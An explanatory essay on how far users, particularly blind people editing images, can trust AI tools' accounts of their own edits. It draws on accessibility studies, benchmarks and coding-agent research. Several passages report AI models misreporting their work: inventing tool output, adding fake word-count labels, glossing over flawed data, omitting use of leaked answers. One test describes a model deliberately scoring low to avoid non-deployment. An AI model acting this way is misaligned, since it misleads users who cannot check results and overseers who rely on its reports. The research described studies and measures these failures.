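# Can Users Trust an AI Tool's Report of Its Own Edits?

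## Checking an edit you cannot inspect

A blind person who asks an AI tool to edit a photograph cannot check the result by looking at it. If she asks the tool to remove one of the two cats in a picture, she has to rely on text to find out whether the cat is gone, and that text usually comes from the same tool that made the edit. The same problem arises with 3D models, documents and computer programs when the user cannot inspect the result. Researchers have studied it most directly in image editing by blind and low-vision people.

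*EditScribe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces its editing system with a scenario about two cats. Amanda, who is blind, has lost her white cat Elsa and wants to post a photo asking people to look for her. In the latest picture, Elsa sits next to Rosa, an orange tabby, so Amanda types an instruction to remove the orange cat. A sighted owner would glance at the screen and see that only Rosa is gone, that Elsa still has her red bow tie, and that the floor where Rosa sat looks like floor. If the edit had also removed one of Elsa's ears, the sighted owner would notice without having known to look for it. Amanda would find out only if some text mentioned the missing ear or she thought to ask.

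Many other people are in Amanda's position. *If We Had the Information That We Need to Interpret the World* (2026), a study of blind and sighted colleagues, describes a blind worker who sent out a document with unintended bullet points and could only say, "I don't know what I did." Sixteen blind or low-vision participants in that study had resorted to asking a sighted colleague to verify their edits. A participant in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people get technical help, said, "I can't just glance and see if it worked." Sighted people can be in the same position when they delegate edits. Someone who asks for changes throughout a two-hundred-page contract, or in a program they cannot read, can see the result but can't usefully inspect it, though they can at least run the program or read ten pages at random.

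Blind people check an AI tool's description of a picture by using their other senses, retaking the photo from a different angle, or running the same image through several apps and looking for contradictions, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). Even so, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) found in *Misfitting With AI* that errors are hard to detect without sight. Edited images are even harder to check, because some of these methods need a real scene to go back to. Amanda can't check the edit by photographing her living room again, because Rosa may well still be sitting there.

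### Four questions about an edit

"Did it work?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

A basic check is whether the picture changed at all, because a tool can return the original, or run an operation with no visible effect, and still report success.

The user needs to know whether the tool made the requested change. If it removes Elsa instead of Rosa, it has changed something, but Amanda is worse off than before. EditScribe made a similar mistake when a user asked for a blue bow tie and it selected and recoloured the cat instead of the tie.

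A side effect is a change that the user did not request, such as Elsa's missing ear. Side effects are probably the hardest of these things to check through text, because the user described the requested change and can ask about it directly, while a side effect could be anything anywhere in the picture. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with 3D models in *Beyond Being Accurate*. Sighted researchers, acting as an AI assistant, read scripted descriptions of models to ten blind and low-vision people, who rebuilt each model in clay and then had to specify a modification to it. The descriptions gave participants a decent general impression but were consistently inadequate for specifying the modification, which required knowing about features "the user did not know to ask about". This finding concerns planning an edit, but it seems likely to hold at least as strongly for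 checking one.

Developers of image tools are aware of side effects. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that is "better at editing only what you've asked for". The announcement gives no rate for unrequested changes, but it reports that OpenAI's image models produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, so even rare side effects could affect many people.

The user needs to know whether the result serves their purpose. Amanda wants a stranger to recognise Elsa. The tool could remove Rosa, touch nothing else, and leave a smear on the floor that makes the whole photo look doctored. One participant who tried EditScribe said, "It seems to complete the tasks but not my intent." A person or tool writing the report can judge this only if the user has explained what the picture is for, and an instruction like "remove the orange cat" doesn't explain that.

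At least one automated system scores some of these separately. *DreamRealm* (2026) describes a pipeline that edits images so that a wrong answer to a question about them becomes the right one. In its worked example, the question is the size of a red block, and the edit has to change the correct answer from "small" to "large". A vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) then scores the edit out of five for edit success, visual plausibility and minimal editing, with pass marks of 4, 3 and 4. Edit success corresponds to the requested change and minimal editing to side effects. Finally, in a blind check, the model is given only the edited image and the original question. In the example, it answered "large". This last step can test purpose because the pipeline's designers wrote the purpose down in a form that a program can check, which is much harder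 to do for Amanda's purpose.

A report can go wrong on any of the four questions, and it can misdescribe the changes themselves in two basic ways. It can claim a change that the tool did not make, which is a phantom change, or leave out a change that the tool did make, which is an omission. In one phantom change, after a user brightened a towel, EditScribe's feedback said that an object resembling a penguin had appeared. A strange claim like this might prompt a user who can't see the picture to ask a follow-up question, but an omission is harder to notice because the report reads exactly like one on a clean edit.

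### How EditScribe works

Sighted people make an edit, look at the result, and then keep it, undo it or try again. EditScribe, a research prototype, tries to give blind users the same cycle in words, which Chang and colleagues called a "natural language verification loop". More generally, a verification loop is a cycle in which a user requests an edit, receives feedback on the result, and then accepts, questions, undoes or repeats the edit.

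The system first uses GPT-4V, the vision-language model that OpenAI offered at the time, to write a general description of the whole photo. A separate program called SEEM then outlines and numbers the objects it detects, and GPT-4V describes the numbered regions one by one. For the cat photo, the resulting list has eight entries, including Rosa as object 2, Elsa as object 4 and the red bow tie as object 8. The list limits what the user can do next. One participant wanted to remove a pill bottle from a bathroom photo, but the list described none of its several bottles as a pill bottle, and the edit failed.

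When the user types something, GPT-4 classifies it as a question or an edit instruction. A question goes to GPT-4V, which answers it. From an instruction, the system extracts the intended operation and the object, which the user can identify by name or by number. Then one of five operations runs:

- Blurring applies a standard filter, Gaussian blur, from the image-processing library OpenCV.
- Removal uses LaMa, an inpainting model, meaning a neural network that fills a hole in a picture with plausible background.
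- Recolouring changes the object's hue, its position on the colour wheel.
- Brightening or darkening adds or subtracts the same amount from the red, green and blue values of each pixel.
- Adding text uses OpenCV again, and places the words on an object or in one of nine positions in the frame.

Pure white and pure grey have zero saturation, so changing only their hue leaves them looking the same. Software can run such an operation on a white object without any error and return an identical image. A record of the steps would include a completed edit, so someone would have to look at the image to discover that nothing had changed.

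After the operation, the user gets four pieces of feedback and can ask follow-up questions, undo the edit, redo it, or move on to another.

### What goes into each report

GPT-4V wrote all four pieces of feedback, but from different inputs. The most useful thing to know about any report on an edit is what the model was given when writing it.

| EditScribe's name for it | Kind of report | Image before | Image after | Instruction | Old and new descriptions |
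|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of Visual Changes | change summary | yes | yes | no | no |
| AI Judgement | verdict | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Updated General Descriptions | re-description | no | yes | no | no |
| Updated Object Descriptions | re-description | no | yes, with numbered outlines | no | no |

A change summary states the differences found by comparing the versions before and after an edit. A verdict is a model's judgement of whether the edit succeeded. A re-description is a new description of the edited result, written without reference to the instruction or the earlier version.

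A fourth kind, which EditScribe does not offer, is the action report. The tool says what it did, based on the instruction or the record of steps, without examining the result. "I've removed the orange cat" is an action report if the tool wrote it without checking the edited picture. The user often can't tell whether the tool checked, because a change summary might use nearly the same words.

Chang and colleagues print the feedback for Amanda's request. According to the change summary, the orange cat is gone, blurred background fills its place, and the lighting and shadows "have been adjusted accordingly". EditScribe's removal operation has no relighting step, so the last claim at best describes how the filled patch looks. GPT-4V got two pictures and no record of the operation, so its account of the process was a guess based on the result.

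The general re-description mentions one white cat with a red bow tie and, behind the cat, "a blurred figure of a smiling woman". Amanda had not yet asked for the woman to be blurred, and the description from before the edit mentioned only a woman smiling down at the cats. The woman may have been out of focus all along and the earlier description omitted this, or the edit may have altered that part of the picture. A re-description can't show which happened, because the model writing it received only the new image.

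A smaller oddity is that the object list marks object 2, the cat, as "removed". A description made only from the new image could not list a cat that isn't in it. The software probably carried the numbering over from the old image. If so, this entry is partly an action report, and the list is less independent of the edit than the table suggests.

The verdict is based on all the available inputs. It calls the edit successful because the tabby is no longer in the object list and the general description now mentions only one cat. Amanda is about to read both of those reports herself. Several edits later, after she has added her phone number, a new general description calls the remaining cat orange. Elsa is white and the orange cat was Rosa, so a reader who can't see the photo might reasonably wonder whether the tool removed the wrong cat at the start. The verdict on the phone number edit cites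 this description as confirming the new text but doesn't mention the colour.

Chang and colleagues intended the differences in input to let users compare the reports, since a model's errors might show up as disagreements. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* criticizes EditScribe, like the earlier image-generation tool GenAssist, for not addressing errors in the descriptions themselves. That is a little harsh, because catching such errors was one of the stated reasons for having four reports. The criticism still has some merit, since one model wrote all four reports and one of them quotes the others.

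GPT-4V is now an old model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 6 December 2024 as the shutdown date for the preview versions of GPT-4 with vision, less than six weeks after the conference where Chang and colleagues presented their system. Image tools have since gained their own checks. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* describes a 2026 OpenAI system that can verify its outputs. GPT-4V's specific errors therefore aren't a measure of current tools. But even a better model can't determine what the original image looked like if it is given only the new one.

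### Three senses of "self-report"

EditScribe's feedback is only loosely a self-report, because GPT-4V writes it after other tools have made the edits. Conventional image software does the blurring, recolouring, brightening and lettering, and LaMa does the removals. The "self" in "self-report" can mean the same model, the same conversation or the same product, and what the writer of the report could know is different in each case.

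An AI tool reports on its own edit in the strictest sense when one model both makes the edit and writes the report. Some current models can do this. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* lists text and images as both inputs and outputs of a single model, and Google's *Nano Banana image generation* calls the ability "native image generation". Such a model's report might in principle draw on information about how the image was made that no outside observer has, though whether it does is a separate question.

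More often the user talks to a chat model, which passes the job to a separate image model and then resumes the conversation. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes how a chat model such as GPT-6 Astra rewrites the user's request before sending it to one of the company's GPT Image models. In its example, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the chat model adds that both animals should be "cute and friendly" and the style warm and heartwarming. xAI's *Image generation* describes a similar arrangement, in which the chat model writes the image prompt and returns the picture with its own text. When such a model writes "I removed the cat", it is reporting on work that a different model did, and the result might match the user's instruction, the rewritten one, both or neither.

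In the loosest sense, a system reports on its own edits when the editor and the software that writes the reports are parts of one application, which the user sees as a single interface. EditScribe is a self-reporting system in this sense, and its verdict is a self-judgement (a system's verdict on its own work) only in this sense. Photoshop's AI Assistant also mixes kinds of software, combining generative AI with conventional editing workflows, according to Adobe Research's *Do it for me, or show me how*. Sometimes the conversation and the editing tools belong to different companies' products. Since March 2026, people have been able to type requests in ChatGPT and have Photoshop's tools carry them out, according to Adobe's *What's new in Photoshop on mobile*.

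A model that checks an edit may not be an independent judge, even if a different model made the edit. In the *DreamRealm* example, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 enlarged the red block and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the result, but Gemini had also planned the edit. It chose the block as the thing to change and specified that the background, the lighting and the other objects should stay as they were. If Gemini had misread the picture while planning, it would have been grading an edit based on its own mistake.

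### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

A user's beliefs about a report are different from how they use it, and a study can easily measure one while appearing to measure the other.

Trust is how reliable a user believes a report to be. The EditScribe study had ten blind and low-vision participants. One said he had "a certain level of trust" in the system but not 100%, and would have somebody look at the picture before he posted it.

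Relying on a report means acting on it, for example by publishing the image. Another participant said she would post the image if the search for the cat were very urgent and nobody was around to check it. She may have trusted the reports no more than he did, but she would rely on them because a possible flaw in the picture mattered less to her than finding the cat.

Trust is calibrated when it is high where reports are usually right and low where they are often wrong. Suppose a tool's reports are nearly always correct about added text but frequently wrong about colours. A user with calibrated trust would accept "the phone number is now in the picture" but ask a neighbour whether the cat still looks white, rather than believing both reports or neither. Calibration is harder to establish than trust or reliance because it depends on how often the reports are correct, which interviews with users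 cannot reveal. One EditScribe participant, a photographer, was warier of object removal than of other edits because earlier software had disappointed him. His caution may have been right, but Chang and colleagues did not count how often the reports on removals were wrong.

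## When the model reports what it did without looking at the result

A tool writes an action report without examining the result, so a sentence like "I've removed the orange cat" can be worded just as confidently when the cat is still in the picture.

A language model writes by continuing the text it has been given. When an edit finishes, that text usually contains the user's request, the model's plan, the command it sent to the editing software, and whatever the software returned, which may be no more than a file name. The most natural continuation is the request in the past tense, so "Remove the orange cat and fill in the floor" becomes "I removed the orange cat and filled in the floor." All the detail in that report comes from the request, so it would be just as detailed if the removal had failed.

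A model can also report a step that it never ran. In June 2026 Anthropic published a test of its model Claude Mythos 5 using 500 prompts that asked it to run code, read a file or query a database, without giving it any tool for doing so. The honest reply was to say that it had no such tool. In about 13% of cases the model led the user to believe that it had run something, and made up the output. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, did this in 5% of cases. Both rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose prompts that a still older model had failed.

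### Error, overstatement and knowing misreport

A false action report can have several causes, and they need different evidence.

A user can show that a report contains an error just by comparing it with the result. If the tool reports "I've removed the orange cat" and the cat is still in the picture, the report is wrong, whatever happened inside the tool.

An AI tool overstates when it claims more than it has established. For example, an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) might write "all tests pass" without having run the tests. This is an overstatement even if the tests would have passed. An investigator can't detect it from the result alone and needs the agent's trace, which records its commands, their outputs and any written reasoning.

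To conclude that a model knowingly misreported its edits, we need information in the trace that contradicts the report and some sign that the model took this information into account. An error message buried in a long log doesn't show that the model took it into account.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* compares agents' summaries with their traces to find unverifiable claims stated as certain, omitted errors, and claims of work the agent didn't do. An agent can do any of these carelessly or knowingly. *Why do models task game* points out that a false claim to have finished a task might come from a crude heuristic or a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted. Anthropic also says there is "no bright line" between a model ignoring a mistake and missing it.

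In one of the clearer cases, from OpenAI, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. The labels didn't indicate that the counts were approximate, and the first sentence has eleven words in the English translation that OpenAI published.

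A report can also mislead without being false. Anthropic had two models analyse user data with a script that counted missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user it had gone slightly beyond the request. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention" of the script, although it mentioned that they pulled the averages down. A user skimming Mythos 5's report could easily miss that the numbers were wrong.

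Amanda would read the same sentence, "I've removed the orange cat", in all of these cases. The distinction matters more to whoever has to fix the tool. Training a model to be honest may stop it from hiding a failure in its trace, but it won't help the model detect a cat that is still in a picture it never looked at.

### What 23,247 pull requests show

The largest body of evidence on such reports comes from programming. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, submitted with a description so that the project's maintainers can accept or reject it. Coding agents now write both the change and the description. Claude Code, for example, edits the files and then describes the changes (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025, *On the Use of Agentic Coding*). An agent can reread its changes before describing them, so these descriptions are not always pure action reports.

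Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1 for how well the description fitted the code:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type component checks whether the agent modified the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type component checks whether the wording suits the kind of job, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted a request as seriously inconsistent if it scored below 0.61.

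By this measure, 406 requests, or 1.7%, were seriously inconsistent. The rate ran from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Claude Code's rate was 0.9%, but that is two requests out of 220.

The score doesn't measure whether individual claims are true, so 1.7% is not the share of false descriptions. A description of a repaired login page can score well as long as the agent changed a plausible amount of code in the right kinds of file, even if none of that code concerned the login page.

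Gong and colleagues tested the score against 600 requests they had labelled by hand. Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the requests it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 0.548, so it missed nearly half of the clearly misaligned ones. Those ratios would result if the score flagged 31 requests, 23 of them correctly, and missed another 19.

Applying both ratios to the full set gives 406 × 0.742 ÷ 0.548, or about 550 misaligned requests (2.4%). This is probably too low, because the hand-labelled sample was chosen to cover the whole range of scores. It therefore had a larger share of low-scoring requests than the full set, and a smaller share of the high-scoring ones among which misses occur. If the detector missed misaligned requests in the full set at the same rate as among the sample's unflagged requests, the total would be nearer 4.6%. A true rate between 2% and 5% seems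 plausible. This range excludes descriptions that were only partly misaligned, which Gong and colleagues treated as aligned when calculating the 1.7%.

The breakdown by problem type covers 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly misaligned. Of these, 45.4% were mainly phantom changes, 22.0% understated the scope of the change, which is a form of omission, and 18.8% contained placeholder or incomplete text. The sample can't show whether agents invent changes twice as often as they leave them out. Of the 974 requests the annotators read, 374 were included because the score had flagged them. The score gives its largest weight to files that a description mentions but the agent didn't touch, so it is better at finding phantom changes than omissions.

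The mix also varied between agents. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while understated scope made up 52.8% of Cursor's. Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's flagged requests, compared with 59.4% of its other requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the code change isn't empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". All this would fit an agent writing a description at the start of a job and never updating it after the job stalled, though the study doesn't establish that this happened.

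*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. It compares 24,014 requests by agents with 5,081 by people, using several measures of textual similarity between each description and its code change. The agents' descriptions scored slightly higher on all of them. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the averages were 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

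The two studies are compatible, because a description's similarity to the code is a poor test of whether it is true. "Added a check for empty passwords" and "removed a check for empty passwords" would be about equally similar to the same code. Gong and colleagues tried using a similarity model of this general kind to detect misaligned requests, and only 8.3% of those it flagged in their hand-labelled sample were misaligned. Ogenrwot and Businge also looked only at requests that maintainers had accepted, which would exclude most of the worst descriptions. Their study is good evidence that agents' descriptions are usually about the right subject.

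### Reports on work that failed

An overall accuracy rate can be nearly useless to someone in Amanda's position. Suppose a tool fails on two edits in a hundred and reports success every time. Its reports are 98% accurate, but she learns nothing from them. She needs to know how often the tool reports a failure when an edit fails.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the model it released in September, covers training, in which a model attempts a huge number of tasks. An automated classifier looked for attempts in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. It flagged 0.18% of attempts by Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% of those by the older Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so these are closer to minimum rates, and in most attempts the model presumably had nothing to hide.

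For Mythos 5, Anthropic had instead tested reports on work that had gone wrong. It gave models the transcript of a programming job with failed tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody had approved, and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral, and others began by praising the work. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did far better than most of its predecessors but slightly worse than Opus 4.8.

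Anthropic made this test hard on purpose by using transcripts in which another model had already misled its user. Because the work was done by other models, the test measured how honestly a model describes a record more than how honestly it describes its own conduct. The gap between a fraction of a percent and more than half still shows how much the rate depends on whether the count covers all work or only failed work.

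The wording of instructions can also affect how honestly a model reports what it did. In another test, models solved problems on Anthropic's internal systems, where they could come across leaked answers. Every Claude model became less likely to mention using leaked information when the instructions described doing so as "cheating". Mythos 5 failed to report a leak in about a quarter of episodes even when the instructions asked it to. The models nearly always admitted it when someone asked afterwards.

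Mythos 5.1 also made false completion claims less often than earlier models in a separate audit, in which another AI model tested its behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic defines a false completion claim as calling a task complete, successful or verified when it isn't.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make honest self-reporting a separate skill. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that ordinary training rewards an answer for many things at once, including correctness, helpfulness and style, so a model can sometimes get a higher reward by appearing to have done the task than by admitting that it couldn't.

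The proposed remedy is a second output, called a confession. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

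In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect a model that cheats on a task to confess honestly. On a hard programming task, an honest solution might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so training will favour the trick. But once the model has used the trick, it can easily describe what it did, and a judge can easily confirm the description. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it will earn more reward than a lie that works half the time.

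An experiment with the word-count task supports this. OpenAI used a weak judge, which was bad at counting, to grade both the letters and the confessions. The model learned to mislead the judge about the letters by adding labels like "(12)". During the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it was reporting nearly every failure.

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of the cases in which it misbehaved.

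In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to state that it had failed a specific objective instead of saying that it was unsure. The result was reversed in one test, where the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers there but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

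The cases that confessions miss matter most to someone checking an edit. OpenAI found that nearly all of them involved genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore works best when the model knows its report is false. A model that damages an image without examining it doesn't know about the damage, so it can't confess it. The list of objectives a model is asked about also often omits side effects, and Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about the listed objectives without ever raising a problem that nobody thought to include.

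*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* raises a further objection. A judge can easily check an admission because it points to something specific, but a confession that everything is fine is as hard to check as the work itself. According to the critique, confessions can help while models are bad at predicting which lies will succeed, but this probably won't last. Amanda already can't check a report that everything is fine.

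### Silent damage in long documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the damage models do to documents, whereas the studies above concern what models say about their work. It used edits that can be reversed. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. The researchers chained ten such pairs, making 20 edits, and tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work.

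They wrote a separate program for each field to measure how much of the content survived. For recipes, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the models edited it almost without loss.

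Most of the damage came from rare, large failures. Round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of it, and half of the runs with Opus 4.6 had no such failure. A user who found the first few edits clean could easily stop checking too soon. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it, and an altered figure in a ledger is probably harder to notice than a missing page.

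Laban and colleagues didn't record what the models told users about these edits, so their results can't show how often reports omitted the damage. But a report that a model writes from the instruction alone can't include the damage, because the instruction didn't ask for it. When four of the models were given tools to read and write files and run code, they scored about six points lower on average by the end than they did without the tools.

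### Do the findings apply to images?

A chat model that passes a request to an image model and then announces success is in much the same position as an agent that summarises work it hasn't checked. The rate of false reports may differ, though, and there are reasons to expect it to be higher for image edits.

Image edits seem to go wrong more often than text edits. Laban and colleagues repeated their experiment with nine image models. After only two edits, none scored above 65% for recovering the original, which is worse than the best text models scored after 20. After 20 edits, the best image models scored 28–30%. The trial used only six sets of images, and the image and text scores may not be strictly comparable, since an image model can redraw a carpet slightly differently without harming the picture. But if unwanted changes are more common in images, a report that just repeats the request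 will be wrong more often.

Failed image edits also leave less evidence than failed code. When a program breaks, the agent's trace often contains a failed test or an error message that an honest model can report. An image tool that removes one of Elsa's ears may return a valid picture with no warning. Barak and colleagues suggest that a confessing model might also draw on internal information about how it produced its answer, though they haven't yet tested how much this helps. A chat model doesn't have that kind of access to the workings of a separate image model.

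Researchers also lack an easy way to measure the problem. Gong and colleagues could check automatically whether an agent had edited a test file, because the pull request lists every changed line. But an image model that redraws the whole picture may alter almost every pixel slightly, and a list of altered pixels would not distinguish a missing ear from a harmless change in the carpet's texture. A person or another model has to work out which changes matter.

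Readers in the pull-request studies could also check the description against a list of changed lines, which Amanda doesn't have when she posts her photo. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the requests that Gong and colleagues flagged and 80.0% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. This doesn't prove that bad descriptions caused the rejections, since they may simply accompany bad code, but most of the flagged requests never became part of the program.

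## Summaries of what changed between before and after

Unlike a model that writes an action report, one that writes a change summary looks at the result, so it might notice that the orange cat is still there or that the white cat has lost an ear.

A correct summary includes every difference, invents none, and gets the direction of each change right. The same two pictures can show that an orange cat has appeared or disappeared, depending on which came first.

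Describing what changed between two pictures is harder for models than describing a single picture. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MinCU* that most vision-language models were designed for one image at a time. Given two, such a model converts each into an internal representation and writes text based on both, rather than subtracting one from the other as an ordinary program could. It can therefore overlook a real difference or describe one that isn't there.

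For example, after a user brightened a towel in a photo of a cluttered bathroom sink, EditScribe reported an added penguin. Brightening can't add an object to a picture. Chang and colleagues don't specify which of the four reports mentioned the penguin. It was probably the change summary or the verdict, since the feedback described the penguin as "added", and a model needs both pictures to detect an addition. The photo was unevenly lit, so the model may have misidentified a newly visible dark shape as a new object, but this is a guess.

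A more plausible error could do more harm. Another participant had blurred a woman in a photo. According to the change summary, she had been removed, but the verdict was only that she could no longer be clearly identified. The participant noticed the mismatch, asked about it, and learned that a blurred figure was still in the background. Someone who read only the summary might have posted the photo believing nobody was in it.

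Participants still liked the summaries, calling them clear and direct. They tended to treat the summary as the facts and the verdict as the system's reasoning about them. Judging whether the summaries deserve to be treated as facts would require measuring how often they are right, in a larger test with a known answer for each pair of pictures.

### Scoring a summary

Researchers long scored these summaries by counting the words they shared with a summary written by a person. A measure called BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words. ROUGE and METEOR work similarly, but METEOR also accepts synonyms.

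*EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how scoring summaries by word overlap can fail. The correct summary is "the tree was removed, and new flowerbed was added", and a model writes "the flowerbed was removed, and new tree was added". Both of the model's claims are wrong, but its summary uses exactly the same words and scores 0.73 on BLEU, 0.79 on ROUGE and 0.76 on METEOR, where 1 is a perfect match.

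Correct summaries can also score badly. If the reference summary is that a brown squirrel was added, and the model writes that the first image has a blue vase while the second has a blue vase and a squirrel, the model is right but scores close to zero. When Yosef and colleagues compared four models from OpenAI and Google, GPT-4 had the best ROUGE and METEOR scores but also the largest share of unsupported claims.

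The problem has worsened as models have improved, because newer models tend to answer in structured lists that look nothing like the short reference sentences. In *DiffCap-Bench*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on an older set of edited photos. It got a BLEU score of 0.7%, lower than the score of InternVL3.5-8B, a much weaker open model.

Yosef and colleagues instead break each summary into separate differences. Each difference has three parts: the object before the edit, the object after it, and the type of action, such as "add", "remove" or "replace". A difference on the model's list matches one on the human list if the action is the same and the objects are similar, as judged by a GPT-4 model. Two measures follow:

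share found = matched differences ÷ differences people listed

share unsupported = unmatched differences on the model's list ÷ differences the model listed

Yosef and colleagues call these "model precision" and "hallucination rate". The former name is confusing, because most researchers would call that measure recall.

One edit in the collection was supposed to turn a carpeted floor into a wooden one. People listed six differences: the floor was now wood, a door had appeared, the bottom of the fridge had grown, a yellow box had grown, the text on the box had gone, and an image had replaced some other text. GPT-4o listed only the floor, so it found 1/6 of the differences and made no unsupported claims. If it had also reported a new lamp that wasn't there, it would still have found 1/6 of the differences, but 1/2 of its claims would have been unsupported.

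GPT-4o's answer contains no false statements, but it omits five other changes, and someone who couldn't see the kitchen would have no reason to suspect them. A summary has to do well on both accuracy and completeness before a user can rely on it.

To count as a match, a summary must get the action right, but it can get some details of the object wrong, such as its colour. EditScribe's claim that the blurred woman had been removed would therefore count as two errors, a missed blur and an unsupported removal. The share of unsupported claims also includes any real differences that the annotators overlooked, so it is probably somewhat higher than the share that models invented.

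### How models did in 2024

EditInspector contains 783 edits from MagicBrush, an existing collection in which people wrote the instructions and marked the area to change. Three paid annotators assessed each edit. By majority vote, 85% of the edits reflected the instruction, although most of these (77% of all edits) had something unexpected, such as a star-shaped hole with a crooked edge. Artifacts, meaning unintended distortions or other anomalies, were significant in 38% of the edits, mild in 57% and absent in 2%.

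Nearly every edit therefore had something to report besides the requested change. People listed about six differences per edit on average.

The models listed between one and three differences per edit. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o named the main change correctly most often, in 39% of edits. It also tied for the largest share of all differences found, at 12%. The share of listed differences that were unsupported ranged from 58% for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, to 87% for InternVL3. GPT-4o listed 1.8 differences per edit and 60% of them were unsupported, so a typical summary from one of the best models then available correctly named fewer than one of the six differences in an edit.

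When Yosef and colleagues counted reversed edits as matches, the share of unsupported differences fell from 60% to 56% for GPT-4o and from 58% to 52% for Qwen2.5-VL. So about one in twenty of the differences these models listed had the right objects in the wrong order, like the tree and the flowerbed.

The 39% looks even worse when compared with a tool that merely repeats the instruction in the past tense. Since 85% of the edits reflected the instruction, such a tool would probably have named the main change more often than any of the models that looked at both pictures. Its action report would be wrong in the other 15% of cases and would leave out every side effect. But the models also did worse when edits had gone wrong. They found about three times the share of differences in accurate edits as in inaccurate ones, and a smaller share of their claims about accurate edits was unsupported.

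Giving the model the instruction can therefore improve its score without making it better at detecting changes. Yosef and colleagues built a system that described the edited area at three zoom levels, chose the descriptions that best fitted the instruction, and had GPT-4 write a summary from them. It named the main change in 75% of cases. Some of the gain may come from the close-ups, but the system could also infer the likely change from the instruction. The annotators wrote their reference summaries by correcting this system's drafts, which would also favour it.

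The models did better on yes/no questions, where a coin toss would be right half the time, though not by much:

| Question about the edit | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Did it carry out the instruction accurately? | 70.3% | Gemini 1.5 |
| Does a given summary describe the difference? | 66.3% | Gemini 1.5 |
| Are there unintended changes? | 65.7% | GPT-4o |
| Does the edited area fit the rest of the scene? | 55.7% | GPT-4o |
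| Is the edited area technically sound, for example not blurred? | 55.0% | GPT-4o |

The models' low scores on whether an edit fits the scene and is technically sound may be partly due to the annotators, who barely agreed with one another on those questions. The annotators agreed better on whether the edit was accurate, and there the models tended to accept inaccurate edits. Most recognised no more than 30% of them, and GPT-4o recognised 47%. In a separate trial, LLaVA, a small open model, answered "yes" for 111 of 120 edits, although half came with a false instruction. Such a bias matters even more when a model's job is to give a verdict.

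The models' summaries were generally best on added objects and worst on removed ones, the kind of edit Amanda asked for. The share of differences they found varied by up to 2.7-fold between the two. On the yes/no question about accuracy, several models did far worse on removals than on other edits, though GPT-4o got 91% of removals right. Removals are probably harder because a good one leaves no trace in the new picture, so the model has to notice that something from the old picture is missing. Only 7.3% of the edits, or about 57, were removals, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

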